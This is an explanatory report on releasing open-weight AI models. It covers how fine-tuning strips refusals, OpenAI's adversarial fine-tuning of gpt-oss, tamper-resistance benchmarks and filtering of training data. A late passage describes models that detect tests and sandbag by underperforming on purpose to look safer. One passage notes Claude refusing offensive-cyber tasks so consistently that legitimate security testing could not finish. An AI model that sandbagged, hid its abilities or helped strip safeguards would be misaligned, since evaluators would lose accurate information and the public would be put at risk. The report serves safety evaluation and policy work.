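# Shared standards for releasing AI model weights, and outside checks on developers' safety claims

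## Open weights and who decides to release them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and modify it. OpenAI, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba have all released open-weight models. The company that trains a model decides whether to release its weights, and companies that test for dangerous abilities first mostly follow their own rules. Critics of this arrangement want common criteria for release and independent checks on developers' safety claims.

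### What a developer publishes

A language model is a very long calculation. It converts a user's text into numbers and combines them with its weights through many layers of arithmetic to predict the next piece of text. Training adjusts the weights, over an enormous amount of example text, until the predictions are good. Training is expensive, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing by comparison. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the technical document for the company's first open-weight language models since 2019, reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on high-end Nvidia processors. Its roughly 117 billion weights fit on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model needs only 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have.

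Most people never handle weights. They use a website or an app, and the company runs the model on its own computers. Several arrangements lie between complete secrecy and complete publication. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies, describes them roughly as follows.

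| Access | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; only the developer uses the model | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted | Use the model through one app or website | Midjourney v7 |
| Programming interface (API) | Send requests from other software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API with fine-tuning | Also train a customised version through the developer's service | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
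| Open weights | Download, run and change the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code | Also study the training, sometimes under licence restrictions | BLOOM (BigScience) |

Most open-weight models are less open than open-source software, though people often call them "open source". Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets anyone use, alter and redistribute it. Most developers of open-weight models withhold the training data and training code, so outsiders can run and modify the model but cannot rebuild it or see what it learned from. Licences also vary. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive software licence, while Meta attaches conditions to its Llama models. Such conditions are hard to enforce once the weights are public. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a study for the Centre for Future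 Generations in Brussels, cites allegations that Llama models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples to change what it does. For instance, someone might want a model to draft legal documents or handle a language with little text online. They train it on a comparatively small set of suitable examples, which slightly adjusts the existing weights. This takes little computing power because the model already has its general abilities.

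The same procedure can remove a model's refusals. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests largely in a late round of training, and another round, with examples of compliance, can undo this. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, counts thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" models, whose refusals have been removed, on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. In research the paper cites, users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something else, and standard tests often failed to detect the change.

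### What a developer gives up

A company that serves a model from its own computers can combine several safeguards against harmful use: trained refusals, filters that inspect requests and answers, account monitoring, and bans for people who abuse the service. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes what happens to these safeguards once the weights are public. Filters are separate programs that run alongside the model, so anyone who runs it on their own hardware can switch them off. Monitoring ends because conversations no longer pass through the developer's machines, and the developer has no customers to vet or ban.

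A model released with open weights keeps the refusals it was trained to give. But Casper and colleagues argue that a user can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so developers can at best make this laborious. The danger that remains after release therefore depends largely on how well safety training survives further training, which is central to the method in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

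A developer that releases a model's weights cannot later withdraw them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it served over the internet, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A hosting site can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues think is a real obstacle for many casual users, but a determined user will find another copy. The developer also cannot force a repair on existing copies, since each user chooses whether to install it.

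Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Evidence on catastrophic misuse is much thinner. Özcan and colleagues acknowledged in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen it on a wide scale, and *AI openness*, an article from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), classes biological and chemical misuse as possible but uncertain. This uncertainty matters more for a published model than for a served one, because a company can't correct a misjudgment after publishing the weights. The stakes have also risen because the best open models are now much closer in capability to the best closed ones, which *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives as the reason for urgency.

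### What everyone else gains

The case for publishing weights is strong, partly because it helps research. Anyone who has a model's weights can study its internals, run any experiment and publish the results without asking the developer. After the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, independent researchers could do safety work on a model nearly as capable as the best ones. Flaws are more likely to be found when more people examine a model, though Bengio and colleagues note that this is not guaranteed.

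Privacy is a more everyday benefit. A hospital or a ministry can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patient records or classified files elsewhere. OpenAI's release announcement, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), names AI Sweden, the telecoms company Orange and the data company Snowflake as early partners. Their uses ranged from hosting the models on their own premises for data security to fine-tuning them on specialised data.

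Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which most countries and nearly all start-ups cannot afford. Open weights let them adapt a finished model to local languages and needs. They also reduce dependence on a few large suppliers. By the OECD's count, more than half of the foundation models offered commercially in 2025 were open-weight. The monetary value of these benefits is unknown. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight AI, so they relied on an analogy with open-source software, which is expected to add about 2.2% to national output in the long run, according to one econometric study.

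Defensive security work may be the most interesting case, because the benefit and the danger come from the same ability. AI agents can find unknown flaws in software, which lets its owners patch them before an attacker arrives. But a defender may be unable to send confidential code to another company, and a model hosted by that company may refuse to help. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that when the nonprofit SaferAI tested models on offensive-cyber tasks in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the benchmark, while GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused nothing. Claude would probably refuse both a security team probing its own network and a criminal attacking someone else's, and GLM would probably help both.

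### How a safety framework produces a decision

When developers weigh these things formally, they use a safety framework, which is a developer's own published rules for which capabilities are dangerous and what it will do about them. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* governed gpt-oss.

OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. It is concerned with severe harm, by which it means harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. For each kind of ability, it sets two thresholds, High and Critical, at which it must act. For example, a model counts as High in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

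Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests, each with a warning score fixed in advance, and collect the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own leaders. The panel can find that the model is below the threshold, find that the model has crossed it, or ask for deeper study. If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report and the panel judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. The panel's recommendation then goes to OpenAI's leadership, which approves or rejects it, and a committee of the company's board oversees the decision.

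This procedure is harder to apply to models whose weights will be published. OpenAI lists three claims that could show that a High model is safe from malicious users: the model resists attempts to draw out the dangerous ability, monitoring catches abusers in time, or only trustworthy people have access. Once the weights are public, OpenAI can't monitor use or restrict access, and attackers can weaken the model's resistance by fine-tuning it. The case for an open-weight release therefore depends on showing that the model stays below High even after a capable attacker has modified it. For this reason, OpenAI instructs testers to try fine-tuning a model if the company plans to release its weights.

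OpenAI decides whether to involve outsiders. It commits to bringing in independent evaluators if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

The rules a company writes for itself can bind it, but the company can also change them. In *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cyber ability, the first model it had put at that level, and accepted that release required stronger safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August, after Astra had come near the Critical threshold.

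### Tests, standards, verification and audits

Arguments about releases often confuse tests with standards. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b by fine-tuning it on biology and cybersecurity data, as an attacker might, and scoring the resulting model. The score alone can't settle whether a model is safe to release, because someone has to decide what score is too high and how hard the testers must try. A standard sets the method and the limit in advance for every developer it covers, which in the case of the Preparedness Framework is only OpenAI.

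Verification means that someone other than the developer establishes from evidence whether a stated claim is true. If an outside laboratory repeated the fine-tuning on gpt-oss and also found that the model stayed below High, that would largely verify OpenAI's claim. A verified claim may still give the public little information about safety. An audit is a broader, structured outside examination of a developer's claims, systems and practices. It requires a stated standard to audit against and access to non-public information, which might include the internal reports and the reasoning of the Safety Advisory Group.

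By these definitions, gpt-oss had tests, a private standard and some outside checking. Three independent groups of experts reviewed the fine-tuning method and recommended improvements, and OpenAI adopted many but not all of them. OpenAI also used both internal and external testing, but it described nothing that would amount to an audit.

### The summer of 2025

OpenAI had planned to publish the model in July. On 11 July its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a delay for further safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote in a post reproduced in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits Pause on Its Meta Killer*. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quoted his colleague Aidan Clark as saying, "This one can't be deprecated." The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the attack tests and concluded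 that gpt-oss-120b had not reached the High capability level in biology or cyber. OpenAI also judged that other open models already came close to gpt-oss-120b's capabilities in biology. It published the weights on 5 August.

DeepSeek published the weights of its V3.1 model on 21 August, with an announcement devoted to benchmark results, new features and prices. Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability at about the same time. Özcan and colleagues complain that neither company presented evaluations comparable to OpenAI's. They allow that both companies may have judged their models safe, but say that without a universal standard "we can only take their word for it". They also criticise OpenAI's approach, which they say may seem sensible but compares each release with a moving target, relies on an internal framework and had no external oversight.

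Outsiders did examine OpenAI's method, so "no external oversight" is fair only if oversight means the power to block a release. According to the paper, hundreds of abliterated versions of gpt-oss, altered so that they no longer refuse requests, have appeared since its release. OpenAI had expected this and had tested such versions beforehand, so their appearance does not show that releasing the model was wrong. DeepSeek's silence in August does not prove that it ran no tests.

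The evidence that emerged about DeepSeek's models came too late to affect the decisions to release their weights, which nobody could reverse. That September, about eight months after R1's weights were released, a paper in *Nature* reported safety results for the model and acknowledged that open sharing brings a risk of misuse, according to Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested V3.1 only after its release. The model handled 97.5 million queries on a single service in its first four weeks, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

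The complaint applies to American developers too. Özcan and colleagues observed that Meta released Llama 4 that spring with no public assessment against its own framework. They also compared Anthropic, which had flagged its closed model Claude Opus 4 as potentially high-risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with DeepSeek, which was openly releasing an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. They acknowledge that general benchmarks are a poor guide to weapons knowledge, so the comparison cannot show that R1 was dangerous. It does show that the two companies made opposite decisions with no common measure for judging which decision was better.

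Concordia AI, which runs a risk-monitoring platform in China, reached a similar conclusion in *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, which says that developers' self-assessments lack both standardisation and independent verification. Even if every developer ran the same test, the public would have to trust the scores developers reported. Inspectors could confirm those scores, but without a shared standard the scores would still come from different tests with different limits.

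## Testing a model with its safeguards removed

Anyone who downloads a model can change it, so a test of an open-weight release has to cover changed versions too. The test should estimate the model's worst-case capability, which is the most harmful performance a capable adversary could get from the weights after modifying them. Nobody can measure this directly, so testers try to do what such an adversary would do. If they are less skilled than the adversary, their estimate may be too low.

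### What refusal rates leave out

Developers of open models have more often reported how many harmful requests a model refuses. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this figure describes only the released version, and a determined attacker will use a modified one.

Another problem is that nearly every model now gets top marks for refusing the harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a standard test, whether or not its developer can still enforce the refusals. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives scores for Inkling, an open-weight model that the American company Thinking Machines Lab released on 15 July 2026, and for other models. Inkling scored 98.6% on StrongREJECT, five other open-weight models scored between 98.5% and 99.8%, and three closed models, including Claude Fable 5, scored between 98.0% and 98.7%.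 FORTRESS, which includes adversarial prompts, separates the models better. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36.0%, Inkling 78.0% and Claude Fable 5 96.0%. That difference matters to a company choosing a chatbot for its customers, but it is little guide to what someone could do with a model after training the refusals away.

Refusal scores also depend heavily on which requests a test uses. GLM-5.2 scored 98.5% on StrongREJECT in the same comparison, yet it refused none of the offensive-cyber tasks that SaferAI gave it.

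Refusals can also hide ability. The released gpt-oss models scored about 0% on one of OpenAI's tests, a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, because they refused to answer. After Wallace and colleagues trained the larger model to comply and to do better at biology, it exceeded their approximate expert baseline of 20%. A model that knew no biology would also have scored 0% before such training, but it would have been much safer to release.

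### The safety gap

The safety gap is a model's score on dangerous tasks with its safeguards removed, minus its score as released.

| Invented model | Tasks solved as shipped | Tasks solved with safeguards removed | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | 4 | 64 | 60 |
| Downloadable | 2 | 40 | 38 |

The hosted model has greater underlying ability and a larger gap between its scores with and without safeguards, but it is less dangerous to offer than the downloadable model, provided nobody steals its weights. The hosted model's developer keeps the weights, so most users will solve about 4 tasks, or somewhat more if they find prompts that get past the refusals. Anyone with some skill can remove the downloadable model's safeguards and solve 40, even though its score as shipped makes it look slightly safer.

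A small gap between a model's scores with and without safeguards does not prove that the model is safe. The gap would be zero for a model that never refused anything, and also for one that could do none of the tasks. For an open release, the relevant score is the one with safeguards removed. The gap shows how much the score as shipped would have understated what the model can do.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the safety organisation FAR.AI, presents software for measuring how much more dangerous a model becomes when its safeguards are removed. The researchers score a model by multiplying how often it complies with dangerous requests by how accurately it answers mostly harmless questions on related science. They would ideally have tested it on dangerous questions, but that would have required an expert answer key, which would be dangerous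 to publish. For example, a model that answers 80% of the science questions correctly and complies with 5% of the dangerous requests scores 0.04. If removing its safeguards raises compliance to 95% and its accuracy stays the same, the score becomes 0.76, a gap of 0.72.

Meta's Llama 3 models gave results in this range. They typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests as shipped, and with up to 95% once the researchers had removed the safeguards. Accuracy on the science questions barely changed, so Meta's safety training had suppressed the answers without removing the knowledge. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, while most of the combined scores as shipped stayed below 0.05. The gap between the shipped models and those without safeguards therefore widened with size, and testing only the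 shipped versions would not have revealed it.

Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models showed the same pattern, but that is still only two model families. Multiplying the two rates is also crude, because the product overstates the danger if a model is worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones on the same subject.

### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

A serious adversary could remove a model's refusals and also train it to be better at the dangerous work. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried both on gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025.

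The team imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in US dollars. They assumed this attacker could not train a comparable model from scratch, since one who could would have little need of OpenAI's weights. The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards, running it on the in-house software OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. When they rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, refusals fell to nearly 0% and the model kept its general scientific ability.

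For biology, the team also trained the model to search the web as it worked, because browsing had raised earlier models' biology scores. The training data included public question sets, material developed with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific, and laboratory protocols with planted errors for the model to find. A novice probably could not have assembled some of this data, so using it helped the team estimate an upper limit on what a novice could gain.

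They then compared the model with human experts on four tests. Some of the expert scores below come from the model card. For that card, OpenAI ran the same kind of attack on the release version.

| Test | What it asks | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Explain steps in creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
| Tacit knowledge | Choose answers that depend on unwritten laboratory know-how | 63% (80th percentile); 80% (consensus) | Between the two |
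| ProtocolQA | Fix errors in published laboratory protocols | 42% (median) | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | Fix errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

The model was strong on written knowledge but weaker at working out why an experiment had failed, even after training on data aimed at that weakness. OpenAI added TroubleshootingBench after outside reviewers recommended changes to the method. The benchmark's protocols came from scientists who had used them in the laboratory and never put them online, so a model could not have memorised the answers.

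To assess whether these scores reached the High threshold, the team compared them with those of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High. A version of o3 without refusals beat the fine-tuned gpt-oss on three of the four tests and trailed it by one point on tacit knowledge. In the model card, o3 came first on tacit knowledge as well. The results may differ because Wallace and colleagues had used a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from shortly before training ended. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, contributed four more tests, on which the fine-tuned model averaged about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1-0528 with browsing.

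The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, but by small margins. It matched Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, slightly beat R1-0528 on ProtocolQA, and was within noise of all three other models on the long-form questions. Its lead was statistically significant only on TroubleshootingBench. The team had not fine-tuned the other models, so the comparison probably understated those models' worst-case scores and overstated gpt-oss's lead.

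For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden string of text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test, on which the model scored 3 percentage points below o3, according to the model card. They also tested it on five cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attacker must chain several steps. Every model scored 0% on these without hints.

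The cyber training had achieved very little, partly because the original gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing helped in only 4%. It usually failed because of general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, struggling with tools or giving up on promising approaches. More attempts would have helped, but the researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-funded attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but doing so on somebody's live system would probably attract attention.

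Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier, and that cyber ability was well below High.

If OpenAI had misjudged o3, the error would carry over to gpt-oss, because much of the argument depends on comparing the two models. The cyber results also reflect only what models could do at the time. According to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Anthropic had reported by April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, and had written working exploits without human guidance.

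### The assessment of Inkling

In July 2026, Thinking Machines followed a similar plan for Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small. Both models accept images and audio as well as text, which gives users more ways to make a harmful request.

Thinking Machines ran three sets of internal tests. The first measured what the models knew about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. The second covered general misuse, including tasks in which the models used tools. The third paired harmful prompts with similar harmless ones in 17 languages, across text, images and audio, which also showed whether the models refused harmless requests. The company reports that both models performed similarly to other open-weight models in all three sets.

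Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release:

| Tester | Area |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse and violations of the company's rules for the model |
| Handshake AI | Conversations with vulnerable users, including self-harm, eating disorders and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and recognition of tests |

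According to Thinking Machines, the testers found no capability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allow. In tests of safeguards, they did not find Inkling's meaningfully weaker than those of its peers. The company found that the models still sometimes complied when a user framed a harmful request indirectly or as role-play, and it advises businesses to run separate filters around the models.

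The company also fine-tuned "helpful-only" variants, which comply with harmful requests, and ran its weapons and cyber tests on them. It found no new uplift (additional help to someone attempting harm), and the variants remained comparable to existing open-weight models. It therefore concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

This was the right experiment to run, but the published account is hard to assess. Thinking Machines gives as-shipped refusal scores to a tenth of a percentage point but no scores for the helpful-only variants. Its *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) also omits them. The company describes training the variants to comply, but doesn't mention training them to be better at biology or hacking, which OpenAI had done. If it did no such training, it measured the models' existing abilities without refusals, and their worst-case capability could be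 higher.

### Safeguards meant to survive tampering

A developer could publish a capable model more safely if its safeguards survived tampering, but so far most have not survived for long. Researchers often measure durability in fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly after the model processes a small batch of examples. Casper and colleagues observe that the inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands of steps or more, while independent attackers have found that the best defences last only several hundred steps.

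*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) likewise reports that even defences designed to resist tampering were easy to undo. To help others find out why, the researchers released 64 models for studying how weak suppression of an ability differs from robust suppression.

Claims of durability depend on what kind of attacker the researchers assume. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) allows the attacker to choose the data, the training method and the number of steps. A defence succeeds if the attacked model still won't comply, or if it complies but has lost its general usefulness. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) assumes a more limited attacker. The developer protects a small, safety-critical part of the weights, for instance by freezing or encrypting it, and leaves the rest open to fine-tuning. The paper excludes attackers who delete, bypass, replace or retrain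 the protected part, arguing that this costs much more than ordinary fine-tuning. That assumption may suit a casual user, but it is a poor fit for the attacker with a seven-figure budget whom OpenAI had in mind.

#### Filtering the training data

Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text.

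Their filter first checks each document for words on a list, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents contain too few of these words to be flagged and go straight into the training data. A small language model then reads the flagged documents and discards those it classifies as hazardous. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the text in the main phase of training.

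The researchers measured the effect with multiple-choice biology questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. On the original test, always choosing the longest of the four answers gave a score of 46%, when guessing should give 25%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone, and built another version that hid the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they performed no worse on unrelated subjects.

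The team then tried to teach the models the missing material. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific text. They were more than ten times as resistant as models with the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous material.

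Ten thousand steps is still a modest obstacle. The attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and someone who can run a hundred steps can usually run thousands. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data may be harder to obtain than computing power. The dataset and tests they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to make. Material on real weapons would presumably be harder to assemble, though nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

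The filtered models had a more serious weakness. When the researchers put a scientific abstract containing the answer into the prompt, the models did well on questions they would otherwise have failed. An attacker could exploit this by connecting a model to a search engine or a library of papers. Adding circuit breaking blocked this tactic, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

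How much this matters is uncertain. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search engine could find the same passages, so the model may add little. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than novices do. If the same is true of models, a model that lacks knowledge of a field would still be less useful to an attacker than one that has it, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

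OpenAI's experience with filtering was less encouraging. It filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous content and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss performed about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. Halving a dataset may leave enough copies of each fact for a model to learn it. Casper and colleagues conclude that results depend on how developers filter, which is hard to study because developers rarely report in model cards how much data they removed.

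Cyber skills are probably harder to filter out. A particular fact about a biological virus may appear in only a few documents, but finding a flaw in software draws on general programming skill, which developers want their models to have. Casper and colleagues list the overlap between offensive hacking and defensive security as an unsolved problem. The gpt-oss results suggest another difficulty. If the model failed at hacking mainly because it managed time and tools poorly, ordinary improvements in those skills would make it a better hacker without more text about hacking.

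### A common test of tampering

Researchers have usually tested their own defences with attacks and measurements they chose themselves, so their results are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) puts attacks, defences and scoring into one free software package. A tester supplies a model and a list of attacks, and the software runs the attacks and scores all the results the same way.

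The benchmark addresses two common faults in such tests. First, an attack may fail only because the tester chose poor settings, so for each pairing of model and attack in the main experiment, the software tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result. Second, fine-tuning can damage a model so badly that it may be of little practical use to an attacker. In one case, Qwen3-8B became highly compliant, but its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 59% to 18%. Hossain and colleagues therefore counted only attacks that lowered the model's score by no more than 10% of its original value.

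Researchers tested 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. They used StrongREJECT to score harmful compliance from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more harmful answers. For every model, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the scores. Most of the models had 8 billion weights or fewer, but smaller trials on models with 32 billion and 70 billion gave similar results.

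Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to three models, and none reliably withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. A defence called TAR lowered the worst score of one published model by 0.12, but that model's general score was about 18%, against about 45% for the undefended version. Another defence, Booster, cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 when it was tuned against a deliberately weakened attack. Every version of the defences in that experiment scored at least 0.82 under the full-strength attack.

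These results are strong evidence that refusal training does not last, but weaker evidence about how dangerous the models are. StrongREJECT measures whether an answer is compliant, specific and convincing, and a small model can give a convincing answer that would fail in a laboratory. The experiments also did not include models trained on filtered data, although filtering was the most durable safeguard in the other studies.

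### How a worst-case estimate can be too low

Any estimate of worst-case capability assumes an attacker with certain resources. OpenAI assumed an attacker richer and better equipped than most criminals, so its estimate may be too high for them. A government could spend far more and could employ weapons scientists to prepare the data. Costs also change quickly. Running the full-precision version of Inkling takes at least 2 terabytes of processor memory, or eight of Nvidia's B300 processors or sixteen H200s. Two weeks after releasing Inkling, Thinking Machines released Inkling-Small, whose compressed version runs on a single B300. The smaller model scored 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, compared with 77.6% for the larger one. An attacker who couldn't afford to run the larger model might have been able to afford the smaller one by the end of the month.

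Testers can also fail to draw out everything a model can do, a problem known as weak elicitation. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and patchy. It covered cryptography well but had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model only basic tools, although earlier work had shown that dividing a hacking task among several cooperating agents can improve results. They also didn't train the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They tried several other techniques in the cyber tests, and none added more than four percentage points, but a better one could have produced a higher score.

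Even a thorough test can go out of date after release, because people keep building better tools for the same weights. Casper and colleagues use the term "capability overhang" for abilities a model has that standard tests do not reveal. They cite research in which a little fine-tuning and longer reasoning raised a model's performance significantly above its advertised level. Test results should therefore include the date and the tools used, and a developer releasing a model that tested close to a threshold should allow for later improvement.

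A model might also detect that a task looks artificial and behave differently than it would with a real user. It might refuse more often in a refusal test, or deliberately do worse in a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging. Either change would make the model look safer than it is.

Fine-tuning offers some protection against sandbagging. O'Brien and colleagues cite several studies in which training on a few examples brought out abilities a model had not shown. OpenAI's approach should help more than compliance training alone, because it rewarded the model for solving the dangerous tasks, and a compliant model can still do a task badly. But a model could in principle perform well on the training tasks and still hold back on the final test. Apollo Research checked whether Inkling recognized when it was being tested, but Thinking Machines has not published how often it did, so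 readers can't tell how far to trust the other scores.

### What a common protocol would have to fix

Before anyone sees a score, developers who want comparable tests need to agree on the attacker's budget, expertise and available data, and on which parts of the model the attacker may change. They also need to agree on whether the attacker only removes refusals or also trains the model for dangerous work. Inkling and gpt-oss both underwent "adversarial fine-tuning", but the published descriptions suggest quite different amounts of effort.

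The protocol should also specify which version of the model to test, ideally the exact weights the developer will publish, and how hard testers must search for a successful attack. It must limit how much ability the model can lose, too. When Hossain and colleagues relaxed their limit from 10% to 20%, some models produced noticeably more harmful results.

The conditions of the test need the same precision, because scores depend on the tools a model may use, the time it gets and the number of attempts. In its capture-the-flag tests, OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and reported the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts, which will usually be much higher than the chance of success in a single attempt. Models with web access can look up the answers, so OpenAI blocked sites that contained them and checked for cheating. Tests should also include some questions that have never appeared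 online. Testers who compare a release with other models should give those models the same tools and adversarial training, which Wallace and colleagues lacked the capacity to do.

A protocol also has to define a meaningful difference. Some of OpenAI's results had margins of error several percentage points wide, so o3's 3-point lead in the cyber test does not establish that it was the stronger model. Testers should decide in advance how many runs to do and how to treat borderline results, or a developer could choose the more convenient interpretation afterwards.

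Finally, developers would have to publish enough for others to judge the work. STREAM, a set of reporting criteria for chemical and biological tests, already covers part of this. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent model reports with STREAM's 23 criteria. At least one report gave some or all of the required information for 16 of them, but individual reports covered far fewer. OpenAI's report on o3, for example, at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests. Developers have already reported most of these items somewhere, so a protocol could reasonably require every developer to report them every time, along with the details of the attack and the modified model's scores.

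## Comparing a release with what is already available

Developers often defend a release by saying that people could already do whatever the model makes possible. OpenAI made this comparison for gpt-oss, and Thinking Machines made it for Inkling. Both were judging marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what existing models and other tools already pose:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without the release

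For example, suppose the yearly chance of a serious AI-assisted attack is 1% if a developer keeps a model's weights private and 1.05% if it publishes them. The marginal risk is 0.05 percentage points, or 5% of the existing risk. The marginal risk would be negative if the release helped defenders more than attackers. Nobody can observe the same year with and without the release, so at least one figure is an estimate. In practice, developers compare test scores and infer the risk from them.

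### Where the test came from

The usual version of the test comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). Most of the 25 authors were academics and policy researchers, but some worked for Meta, Hugging Face or GitHub, which all had an interest in open models. They thought that researchers were talking past each other because few specified what they were comparing open models with. An open language model can give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but so can a web search. In an article for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, they called one MIT study a cautionary tale because it lacked such a comparison.

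Kapoor and colleagues borrowed a method from computer security and divided the assessment into six steps. They tried it on two threats and got very different results.

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals or groups target acquaintances and public figures |
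| Existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping software already exist |
| Existing defences | Layered security; rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms take down known images |
| Evidence of marginal risk | No known malicious use of open models for this | Many documented cases; non-experts can use models tuned to depict a particular person |
| Ease of defending | Defenders can use the same models | The models run on phones and laptops, so stopping their spread is generally not feasible |
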